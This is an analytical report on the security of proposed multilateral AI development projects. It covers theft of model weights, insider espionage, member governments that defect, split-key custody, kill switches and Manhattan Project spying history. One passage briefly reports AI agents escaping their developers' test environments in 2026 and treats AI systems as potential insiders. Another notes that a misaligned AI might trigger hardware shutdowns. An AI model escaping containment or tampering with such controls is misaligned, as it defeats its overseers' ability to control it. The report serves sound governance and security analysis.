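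Suppose, for illustration, that strict security slowed the project by a quarter. The project would then lose three months of its lead every year to a rival working at full speed. In the earlier example, a single theft of methods shortened the lead by five months, so within two years the security would shorten it more than that theft did. A project would do better to impose the strictest rules on only the weights and a few crucial methods, and accept that some of the rest will leak.

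Nevo observes that companies also have a competitive reason to hold back on security, since a developer who invests heavily in it loses ground to those who don't. If governments put all their developers under one project, or held them to one security standard, those developers would no longer put that pressure on each other, but a foreign competitor could still take advantage of any delay.

### Insiders

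Perimeter security does not stop insiders, who have authorised access. RAND puts insiders at security level 3 (SL3), alongside skilled criminal groups, because a strong defence against either requires similar investment.

The clearest case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In 2022 and 2023 he copied confidential material to a personal account, including thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers. At the time he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the Dutch companies ASML and NXP to three years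 in prison for passing semiconductor information to Russia.

Both men took methods and designs rather than weights. Ding was convicted nearly three years after he last copied material. The conviction may deter others, but it came much too late to contain what he had taken. The known cases also can't show how common insider theft is, because they include only people who were caught.

Employers can make insider theft harder. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden took a large collection of secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Vetting is the other main defence, and governments have an advantage in it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5, since they lack the powers and records that states use for security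 clearances.

Vetting also shrinks the pool of recruits. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and an American background check can take months or years. Belfield notes that many government facilities require citizenship and reject people whose friends or relatives in hostile countries could be threatened. A multilateral project could not require a single nationality. Its members would have to accept one another's clearances or agree on a common procedure, and an applicant rejected by one country might apply through another.

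An AI system can behave like an insider. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents left the test environments their developers meant to keep them in, and that autumn scientists wrote a letter asking for containment standards. Thiergart and colleagues expect most defences against spies to work against such systems too, but leave measures specific to AI for a later draft.

### Whether more members mean more thefts

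Each country that joins may bring more staff, another vetting system and another site for a thief to target. Contractors add more people who could steal the technology. A. Q. Khan was working for a Dutch subcontractor when he obtained the centrifuge designs he took to Pakistan. But if several laboratories merge into one project, a thief has fewer places to attack. Whether the overall risk of theft rises or falls depends on how many sites there are and how well the project protects each one.

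In a simple model of this trade-off, *n* sites each have an independent yearly chance *p* of a successful theft, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are invented because nobody has reliable ones.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five separate laboratories, 20% each | 67% |
| One project, nine sites, 5% each | 37% |
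| One project, nine sites, 15% each | 77% |
| One project, eight sites at 5% and one at 50% | 67% |
| One project, three sites, 15% each | 39% |
| Five laboratories at 20% and a project with nine sites at 5% | 79% |

With nine sites, the project's overall risk of theft equals that of the five laboratories when the risk at each site is about 11.7%. To be safer overall, the project must make each site much safer than a private laboratory. Eight well-protected sites and one bad one are together no safer than the five laboratories, so a common standard, enforced by inspections, matters more than excellent security at the project's headquarters.

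Not every member needs a site. If nine governments kept the technology at three places, even a 15% risk at each would give a lower total risk than the five laboratories. MAGIC's single facility and Belfield's US-based clusters follow the same logic. A government can contribute money and chips, and vote, without having a copy of the weights.

The last row of the table applies to projects that don't replace existing laboratories. The bridge powers' partnership would leave every American and Chinese laboratory operating, so it would add targets without removing any. Belfield's project would do the same until the existing projects merged into it. MacAskill's proposal would halt frontier training elsewhere in the member countries. That would remove the leading American companies as separate targets, but Chinese laboratories would remain unless China joined or accepted the limit.

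The project's nine sites would probably use the same chips, software and clearances, so one flaw could expose them all. For a given risk at each site, this lowers the chance of at least one theft. If an attack that worked at one site worked at all of them, nine sites with a 15% risk each would have a total risk of 15%, compared with 77% if the sites were independent. On the same assumption, the five laboratories' total risk would fall to 20%, and the project would be safer if its risk per site were below 20%.

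Attackers also choose their targets, so a state that fails at one site will try another and look for the weakest. If five laboratories became one project, spies who had divided their efforts among the five could all concentrate on it, and that alone might raise the risk at each site.

A theft from the project could do more damage than a theft from one of several competing laboratories, because the thief could get the laboratories' combined work instead of the work of just one, which may not be the best. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a centralised American project without enough caution and security might harm national security more than leaving development to private companies. The same reasoning applies to a multilateral project.

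The risk of theft accumulates. Even in the best of the nine-site cases, a risk of 37% a year becomes 75% over three years if nothing changes. For the five laboratories, the three-year risk would be 96%. A project with good security might keep its weights from being stolen for a year or two, but it would be unwise to plan on keeping them safe for a decade.

### Belfield's ranking of national, allied and private projects

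Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure, a US-led allied project second and a private one third. He puts the allied project first on five of his six other criteria (legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse) but considers it the least feasible.

He puts governments above companies because governments can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and computers. Companies face competitive pressure to move quickly, and some of the vetting that SL4 or SL5 requires might count as illegal discrimination if companies did it without a government mandate. RAND's scale supports his argument, since much of the security added between SL3 and SL5 depends on help from intelligence agencies.

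The allied project comes second because more governments would have access to its secrets. Belfield acknowledges that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, but notes that several of the other spies were American. He thinks careful design could reduce the added risk. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and develops weapons with them. In his plan, American agencies would run security at clusters on American soil.

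A multilateral project's security would depend largely on where it kept its weights and chips. Belfield says that a cluster distributed among several countries would have worse information security, but he leaves open the possibility of sending weights to licensed organisations in each member state. A project that did so, or that placed half its chips abroad as MacAskill proposes, could be much less secure than a national project and perhaps less secure than a well-run company. A project that kept its weights at a single American site might be nearly as secure as a national one, with the extra risk coming mostly from allied staff who knew its methods.

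The ranking also does not account for how one country's choice affects what others build. Belfield suggests that allies excluded by the United States could pool their chip industries, researchers and energy in a rival project, though he doubts this would be easy. If they succeeded, thieves would have a second target, and the United States would have no say in its security.

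## Member governments that copy the technology or break away

Defences against outside spies do little to stop a member government that decides to break the agreement, because that government already has access to the multilateral project. Its citizens work in the laboratories, its officials sit on the board, and its police may control the site of a data centre.

### Four forms of defection

A government can secretly copy the weights or methods while remaining a member. Any member whose staff can reach the decrypted weights could try this. A host country could also use its own law to order the project's contractor to hand over a copy and say nothing. A government that succeeded would have a working model it could use without the project's limits. The other members might never find out, because copying leaves the original in place. Their best chances of detecting it would be a record of an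 unusual data transfer, an informer, or signs that the government had abilities it shouldn't have.

A parallel national programme goes further, using the project's methods to build a separate model at home. This takes many chips. MacAskill's draft treaty limits unapproved training to 10^27 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run at that limit would take 29 million chip-days. On the 2025 figures from Abecassis and colleagues, all the AI chips in the United States could finish it in 27 days, while those in the other six G7 countries combined would take a year. China has about a fifth as many as the United States, and its chips would take four and a half months. These holdings are growing and better methods reduce the compute required, but for now few governments besides those of the United States and China could run a parallel programme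 at the frontier.

Other members could watch for large chip purchases, new power lines and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. But a country with many commercial data centres could easily explain these signs away. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only when scientists defected.

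A host government could also seize a data centre in its territory. It would get the chips, the encrypted files and possibly the decrypted weights still in the chips' memory. The other members would know within hours, but they would be unlikely to retake the building by force. MacAskill worries that the United States in particular might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI.

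Finally, a member could withdraw openly and take its trained staff, along with their tacit knowledge and whatever methods they remembered. Even then, few could prove that its next model relied on the project's methods, since good teams often rediscover such methods independently. The government might not get all its people back, though, because some would prefer to keep working with the project's chips and their colleagues.

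Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it doesn't settle what a departing member must return or stop doing. The members would replace this interim agreement within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A member could use the renegotiation to leave.

*Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to restrict AI research suggests one way to keep track of trained people. Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises those who do forbidden work. The agency might notice a national team forming around staff who had returned from the project. But it would answer to the government that the other members suspected, so they would also need their own inspectors.

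### Giving members less to take

The simplest safeguard is to admit few members. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or requiring every member to accept a system of AI governance first. A small group has fewer members that might defect, but it leaves more countries outside with a reason to build their own models.

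Tiered membership could let a project admit more countries without treating them all alike. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* outlines such a structure for a group of government bodies that test AI. A permanent core, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, would make decisions with one to three rotating members, and affiliates and observers would give advice. A development project could also use tiers to limit technical access. For example, founders might have staff in the laboratories, while later members received only profits and the use of finished models.

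Managers can divide the project's work into compartments, but this is harder to do with safety researchers, who need to examine the models closely. Ho and colleagues discuss an international safety project whose participants would get access to advanced models from leading developers. They warn that a participant could copy the weights illegally, clone the model from its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it.

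They also point out that different kinds of safety work need different access. People who test a model for dangerous abilities, or attack it to find weaknesses, can often work through an interface that returns only the model's answers. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but may be able to use an older model. If a project gave visiting researchers a model that outsiders had already matched, copying it would do little harm. Someone would still have to check the newest model for faults that older ones lack, and a project would probably limit that work to a small, closely vetted group.

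*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and others, argues that the security risks and benefits of working with a rival depend on the research topic. A government could therefore refuse to share training methods with another country and still work with it on some safety problems.

Most members could receive only the model's outputs, not its weights, much as partners in European uranium enrichment share the fuel without all learning how to build the centrifuges. This protects the weights well, although members could still distill the model by training another on its outputs. Sastry and colleagues also consider sending the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which they say would be extremely challenging to do securely. They think the project could publish a model's weights once better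 models had overtaken it and the risk was low enough.

Members that receive only outputs depend on whoever runs the model. According to an opinion article in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. This was not defection, because no treaty forbade it, but an ally that saw it happen might want its own copy of a model in case the host cut off access again. Strict limits on access make copying harder but also give members more reason to try it.

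*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a model for running a joint laboratory and making decisions in it. The paper also considers how to protect the laboratory's research secrets and how the laboratory should respond if advanced AI developed elsewhere threatened global security. A TIME article about MAGIC draws a similar comparison, noting that governments ban research on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to very secure laboratories, but only supervise most drug research.

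The comparison with pathogen laboratories works well for accidents and for deciding which research needs the strictest rules, but it is less helpful against defection. Airlocks and protective suits keep a pathogen away from the public, but they do not stop the government that owns the building from taking a sample. A joint AI laboratory would also need some way to stop its host government from taking the technology.

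### Banning frontier training outside the project

A ban on large training runs elsewhere would make a parallel programme a clear breach, so other members wouldn't have to prove copying. MAGIC and MacAskill's plan both include such a ban. To enforce it, members would have to know where the large clusters are and what their owners do with them. Belfield suggests a related agreement under which countries could buy the best AI chips only if they accepted oversight of large-scale training.

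The ban would work best against countries with few chips, which are also the least able to break it. It would become less effective as better methods let developers reach a given ability while staying below the limit, although MacAskill's project could lower the limit over time. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, which would make runs harder for inspectors to find.

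Sastry and colleagues suggest that members of a joint project build up their investments "tit for tat". Each contributes a little, sees whether the others do the same, and then contributes more. A country that becomes worried about safety or security can hold back its next contribution. As the contributions grow, members become less likely to have enough left over for a secret project of similar size.

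Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States has 75, China 15 and everyone else 10. If every country except China put half of its compute into a project, the project would have 42.5 units. The United States would still have 37.5 units at home, enough for a hidden project nearly as large. The United States would have to contribute about 59 units, almost four-fifths of its compute, to bring what it kept below a quarter of the project's size. The US government is unlikely to offer that much, because American companies need much of that compute to serve their customers. The smaller members would have only 5 units left between them after contributing half, far too little for any of them to build a hidden rival.

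Contributions on this scale would therefore reassure the United States about its allies long before they gave the allies the same assurance. To trust the United States, the allies would also need to see how American companies were using the compute that stayed outside the project.

### Dividing the data centres and installing kill switches

MacAskill's main protection for the allies is to put half of the project's computing capacity outside the United States. If the US government seized the American sites, the other members could continue the project with the remaining data centres. But this arrangement may also make copying easier, because more governments would have a site within reach. If the project ran its best model at every site, each host could try to copy it.

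He would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches that disable the data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues also want methods to abort training, but to stop a run in which a model shows dangerous abilities. A switch for that purpose can rely on the host's cooperation, whereas one meant to stop the host has to work while the host is trying to defeat it.

If the switch waits for a command from abroad, the host can cut the connection first. A better design would stop the chips unless they regularly received permission to run. Sastry and colleagues describe chips with a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. When the licence expires, the chips slow down or stop working. With a daily licence, a host that cut the connection would lose the use of the chips within a day. However, a fault in the licensing system could also disable the chips of a host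 that had done nothing wrong, and Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might learn to trigger the shutdown. They call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and say that nobody has proved it feasible or robust.

The project would also have to decide how many founders must agree to a shutdown, which MacAskill's draft leaves open. Suppose any one of the nine could act alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so wrongly because of an error, an intrusion or a political quarrel. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year would be 17%. Requiring three founders to agree would make wrongful shutdowns much rarer, but if seven founders defected together, the other two could not stop them.

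MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse these switches. In a milder version he mentions, each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies would own about 22% of the chips, and destroying them would leave the United States with the rest. Even a complete shutdown would come too late if someone had already copied the weights elsewhere, because American companies have enough chips to run the model in data centres without the switches.

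A related idea from Sastry and colleagues is to require several parties to approve a large training run. The chips would start only after all the required parties had signed the job cryptographically. The paper compares this with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also notes that each party with a veto could block useful work, and that the parties would need to know enough about a run to judge it, which could expose secrets. Mathematical proofs that confirm a claim about a run without revealing the details might help, but they need more research.

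### Splitting the key to the weights

Under split custody, the project encrypts the stored weights and divides the key among members, so no member can open the weights alone. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each share is as long as the secret itself, so it makes more sense to divide a short key than a terabyte of weights.

Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any two members should be able to recover it. The project chooses a random slope, say 3, and uses the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at the key. It gives one member the point where *x* is 1 and *y* is 10, another the point (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read the key off the axis. One member alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

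To require six members, the project uses a curve with five random numbers, *a* to *e*, in place of the line:

*y* = key + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³ + *dx*⁴ + *ex*⁵

Six points determine this curve, but if only five are known, every possible key has a curve that fits them. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five shares make no key more likely than any other.

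MacAskill's project would have nine founders and require two-thirds of them to agree. Any six shares would therefore rebuild the key, while five would reveal nothing about it, and any four founders could block the others by withholding their shares. A higher threshold would require more founders to agree but let a smaller group block the rest.

| Shares needed, out of nine | Largest group that learns nothing | Fewest founders who can block |
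|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |

If opening the weights required six of the nine shares, the Five Eyes countries would be one share short, and the other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would have just enough shares to stop them. Split custody would restrain the United States much more than the voting rules do, because the United States would hold a majority of the votes but only one share.

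Six of the other eight founders could also rebuild the key without Washington, although the treaty would forbid them to use it. The United States would probably object. The project could solve this by dividing the key into two required parts, giving one to the United States and sharing the other among the allies. Washington would then be sure of a veto but still couldn't open the weights by itself.

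The scheme needs upkeep. If four founders lost their shares or could not respond in a crisis, nobody could open the stored model. If a founder left, the project would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and issue new shares. The old shares would still open any earlier encrypted copy that somebody had kept.

A greater weakness is that the divided key protects a model only while it is in storage. Running the model requires decrypted weights in the chips' memory, and a project that served customers all day would keep them there for months. During training, the chips change the weights constantly, so a new model exists in usable form before anyone has encrypted the finished version. In both cases, the usable weights are in a building that one government controls.

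Methods are even harder to protect this way. The project can encrypt stored code and documents, but researchers have to read them to do their work, and encryption can't protect what they remember. Split custody therefore helps stop a member from taking a finished model, but does almost nothing against one that plans to leave with its staff and train another.

### Whether the host can defeat the hardware

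Specialised hardware could in principle protect model weights while they are in use. Some processors keep data encrypted in the computer's main memory and decrypt it only within a protected area. They can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software they are running. The founders could then release the decryption key only to chips whose attestation showed that they were genuine and running approved software. The host would be unable to read the model even though it owned the machines.

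Research published in 2025 gives little reason to rely on this against a government that owns the machines. University teams defeated the protections in widely used Intel and AMD processors by placing small devices between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost from tens of dollars to around a thousand. In some attacks the researchers also extracted the secret keys used for attestation, so that a compromised machine could pass as a secure one. The manufacturers replied that their products were not meant to stop such attacks. The SL5 task force noted that commercial AI chips are not built to withstand physical attacks either.

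These results concern particular products, and later products may be better. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small devices that erase the keys if someone opens the case. A cluster with many thousands of chips is much harder to seal, because it needs power, cooling and frequent repairs. A government could also study spare chips in its own laboratories for years before tampering with the ones in the data centre.

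Until such hardware exists, a project could get more protection from seals, cameras and foreign staff who are always on site. These could force a determined host to act openly, though they would not stop it. Other members would then know about the theft and could change their keys, stop sending new models and chips, and decide on a penalty. These measures would help a good deal against secret copying, which might otherwise go unpunished, but much less against a government willing to seize the site openly.

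### What a member gains by staying or leaving

Because no safeguard fully removes members' ability to defect, much depends on whether they would want to. A member that stays in MacAskill's project gets its share of the profits, influence over decisions, the right to buy frontier chips and continued access to new models. If it leaves with a copy of the technology, it can use that copy as it likes, including for military purposes the project forbids, but it gives up the improvements that the others go on to make.

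This example gives these benefits invented values. Staying is worth 10 points a month. Leaving with the project's best model is worth 14 at first, because the government no longer has to follow the rules, but that value drops by one point for each month that the government's model falls behind the project's. The lag changes as in the earlier example of a rival that begins eight months behind.

| What the departing member has | Value of staying for two years | Value of leaving for two years | Monthly penalty needed to make leaving no better |
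|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 240 | 180 | None |
| Weights, methods and enough chips | 240 | 270 | 1.25 |
| A model able to keep pace with the project through its own research | 240 | 336 | 4 |

A member that has only the model weights loses by leaving, even without a penalty. One that has the methods and a large computing cluster gains slightly, but a modest penalty would deter it. If the copied model can do its own AI research, the member never falls behind, and the penalty needed to deter it is more than three times as large. The temptation to leave would therefore be strongest when the project succeeded in building AGI.

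If a larger share of the profits made staying worth 11.25 points a month, the second member would have no reason to leave, and nobody would have to punish it. A trade ban, like the one in Forethought's design, reduces the value of leaving. Cutting off chips would also reduce a government's income, and because the government couldn't replace or add chips, it would gradually move from the second row towards the first.

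Secret copying is harder to deter than breaking away because the government can also keep the benefits of membership. If the other members have a 20% chance of discovering the copy, the penalty must be more than five times what the government gains from it. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would reduce that to twice the gain, which is another reason to put foreign staff and cameras on every site.

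Small members are fairly easy to punish. Partners can expel them, as the United States did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, and most of them could not run a frontier project alone. The United States would be harder to punish. MacAskill's draft makes enforcement a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and it does not bar the accused country from voting. The United States would have more than half of the votes, so it could block any penalty against itself.

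The allies would still have some leverage outside the voting rules. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that it and the other three founders in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States or sell to China instead. He presents these threats as ways to get Washington to join, but they could also discourage it from leaving. A cutoff would take effect slowly, since installed chips would keep working. An American government that believed it had AGI might accept the loss of new chips, especially if it expected the system to help find a substitute.

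The allies should therefore not count on sanctions to stop an American seizure at that moment. They would be safer with their own working data centres and copies of the latest encrypted weights that they could decrypt without American consent. Washington would probably resist letting them decrypt the weights independently, so the allies would have to secure that right before the project began, while the United States still needed their money, researchers and chip industries.

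### The dispute over including China

If China joined and kept its promises, the project would no longer face its strongest outside rival. But China could also cheat as a member and use what it had learned in a large programme of its own.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and giving the combined lab enough money, chips and talent to remain the best in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model. They fear that a race between the two countries could lead to war before either won, because the one that fell behind might attack to stop the other from gaining permanent military superiority. They argue that a promise to share models would not help, since each country could keep a better one hidden.

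On this view, the aim is for the United States and China to advance together, so the flow of ideas between their researchers would be an advantage, and technology reaching China would not be an objection to the project. Leaks to third parties would still matter.

The plan does not fully solve the problem of hidden models. Both governments would know the joint laboratory's methods, and either could add a private improvement and train a better model at home. The laboratory would stay ahead only if neither had enough spare chips to do this, so the two countries would need to inspect each other's data centres. Goldstein and Salib also want them to divide the compute for running models roughly equally. If they divided all their AI compute this way, the United States would have to give China 40% of what it has, which an American government seems very unlikely to accept.

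Belfield rules China out because of the risk of espionage, and IAPS expects that the United States and its allies might hesitate to admit the Chinese government even to a network for AI safety. IAPS still sees reasons for some Chinese involvement, because China is important in frontier AI and appears willing to take part in international governance. But if China were excluded, it would keep building its own models, would probably try to steal the project's, and would have no obligations to the members.

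MacAskill takes a position between these. He assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but he would let China join later if it bought equity and accepted the limit on training. China would receive votes, profits and the right to buy frontier chips, but no share of the key. The project could give China access to finished models while keeping Chinese staff out of the compartments that handle its most important methods.

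China would learn much less under these terms than in a joint laboratory, because it would see the models' outputs but not the most important methods. The chips may be the larger risk, because China could buy them as a member and then leave with a stronger base for a national programme than it had before joining. The project could reduce that risk by selling chips in stages, each after a successful inspection, similar to the gradual investments that Sastry and colleagues propose.

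It is doubtful that China would agree to join. It would have to stop its own frontier training and admit inspectors, in return for a minority stake in an organisation where the United States could win most votes alone. It has a strong AI industry to give up and is trying to make its own chips, so the offer may become less attractive each year. If China declined, it could still respect the training limit as a non-member and receive the benefits of a country in good standing. If the members could verify that it was keeping to the limit, they would have restrained their main rival without showing it how the project works.

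## The atomic bomb project and the 1946 plan for international ownership

The United States, Britain and Canada faced several of these problems in the 1940s, when they built the first atomic bombs together. Spies passed the design to the Soviet Union, and after the war Congress shut Britain and Canada out of the work. In 1946 American officials drew up a plan for an international body to own the dangerous parts of the technology, a forerunner of MAGIC.

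### A joint project with limits on sharing

Britain began the first organised effort to build an atomic bomb but could not spare the resources in wartime. It paused that effort, joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner and sent its experts there (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Canada supplied uranium and housed a laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and exiled French scientists worked on reactors.

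Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms at Quebec in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, commits the two countries never to use the weapon against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving third parties information about it. Canada did not sign, but according to the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill sent its prime minister a copy and told him that a Canadian, C. D. Howe, would sit on the committee overseeing the work.

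Even the partners did not share everything. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange results freely, but the committee had to approve special arrangements for sharing the design and operation of large plants. About two dozen scientists from the British mission joined the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but the British had no access to the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

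General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also divided its own staff into compartments. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they had little to reveal. But at Los Alamos, the director, physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss problems across groups, and he held regular meetings for them to do so. This probably helped them finish sooner, but it meant a spy at Los Alamos could learn about much more than his own job.

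Compartments also kept information from people who needed it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 American military planners chose Soviet targets that would have required 196 bombs, counting reserves. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year.

### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and become a British citizen. He had been passing secrets to Moscow for about two years when he reached the United States with the British mission in late 1943. In New York he reported on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb that included its materials and main dimensions.

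Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who had joined Los Alamos at 18, told Soviet intelligence about implosion in late 1944, independently of Fuchs. Soviet officials feared that the Americans might be feeding them false information, so two separate accounts were more useful than one.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Montreal, knew much less about the bomb itself. He reported on reactors and on American research he had seen during visits to Chicago. He also handed over tiny samples of enriched uranium and uranium-233, another material that can sustain a chain reaction.

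Keeping foreigners out would have stopped Fuchs, the most important source, but not Hall. It also would not have stopped David Greenglass, a machinist from New York who sketched parts of the bomb's explosive system, or George Koval, who was born in Iowa and spied at plants in Tennessee and Ohio. Foreign participation did create one weakness. British officials cleared Fuchs despite knowing of his communist past, and Groves relied on their assurance. Members of a multilateral AI project that accepted one another's clearances would run the same risk.

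The Americans and British discovered these leaks too late to limit the damage, and the same happened in the recent theft from Google. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945 exposed Nunn May, but Nunn May had already delivered his samples. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. Prosecutors never charged Hall.

The US government provided some of the help. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published a semi-technical account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Soviet secret police had the Smyth Report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication, partly to show his staff what they could now discuss, and believed the report would be of little use to Moscow. For the second edition, he removed a passage about an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, but Soviet readers compared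 the two editions and found the missing passage.

### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, later confirmed that it was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without intelligence about the American design, the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that the intelligence had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months.

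Holloway's dates fit what the Soviet designers did next. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy. But by then they had learned from the American design, so they might have taken longer without it.

Others think the spies saved less time. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, stresses that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, distrusted the stolen reports. Beria used them largely to check his scientists' work, and the scientists still had to repeat the measurements and calculations. A shortage of uranium also slowed the project. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, estimated that the roughly 100 tonnes of uranium compounds that Soviet teams found in defeated Germany saved about a year.

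The two explanations overlap, since a project can test a bomb only when it has both a design and enough plutonium. If the plutonium was going to be ready in 1949 anyway, stealing the design saved two years if Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 to finish their own, but only one if they could have finished by 1950. The estimates therefore depend on how fast Soviet designers would have worked without Fuchs, which nobody can observe. One to three years seems a reasonable estimate, and the lower end is more likely if uranium was the main constraint.

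American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves expected the monopoly to last much longer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his control of secret information helped him win the argument, because he could tell critics they did not know the facts. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Managers of an AI project could make the same mistake if they kept evidence about rivals from the people best able to judge it. They might then slow down for safety because they believed they were years ahead, when their lead was only a few months.

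### The partners who built their own bombs

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. A State Department paper describes a "new orientation" in the relationship after the Japanese surrender. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped Americans from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain and Canada. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises when they voted for the act.

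News of the Canadian spy ring, which broke in February 1946, had increased support for secrecy. But Fuchs had given Moscow the design more than half a year earlier. The new law therefore did more to deprive a partner of information than to protect the bomb's design from the Soviet Union.

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, argued that autumn that Britain needed its own bomb so that American officials could not talk down to it. The government decided to build one in January 1947. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952. The Americans resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The cut-off probably delayed the British bomb by some years, because British scientists had to repeat work Americans had already done, but it also strengthened the case in London for an independent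 weapon.

A rule on third parties is hard to apply when a partner has other commitments, as the French case shows. Five scientists who had worked in France joined the Canadian programme. Three of them told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa in July 1944. That November another, Hans von Halban, went to Paris and spoke to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a leading nuclear physicist and a communist. The British had allowed the visit because of promises they had made to the French scientists before the Quebec Agreement, but Groves considered it a breach of that agreement.

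After the war, several of the group took their experience home to France. Lew Kowarski, who had led construction of Canada's first reactor, did the same for France's first, which started up in 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had studied the chemistry of plutonium in Chicago and Montreal, led the French work on extracting plutonium. These men gave France knowledge of reactors and plutonium, but they had not worked on the bomb's design.

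| Country | Main help from the wartime project | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stolen design and reports, and the Smyth Report | August 1949 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and in Canada | October 1952 |
| France | Scientists who had worked in Canada | February 1960 |

Britain finished its bomb three years after the Soviet Union, even though some of its people had helped design the American bomb and the Soviet Union had only secrets from that work. Much of this gap came from differences in resources and priorities. Stalin gave his project almost anything its leaders asked for, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more than the Manhattan Project. Britain was short of money after the war, and France did not commit to building a weapon until the 1950s.

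### How much depended on tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered another reason for the delays. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of later nuclear programmes. The designers described skills that took years to learn from colleagues and from tests, such as judging how far to trust a computer simulation that only approximated the physics.

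Los Alamos tested the first atomic bomb a little over two years after it opened. The Soviet Union and Britain had good information about that bomb, but the Soviet Union took four years after the war to build its own, and Britain took more than five from its 1947 decision to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that both countries should have been much faster than the Americans if documents conveyed everything. They suggested that nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented if designers stopped work for long enough and trained nobody to replace them. A country could still redevelop the weapons, but would have to relearn the skills.

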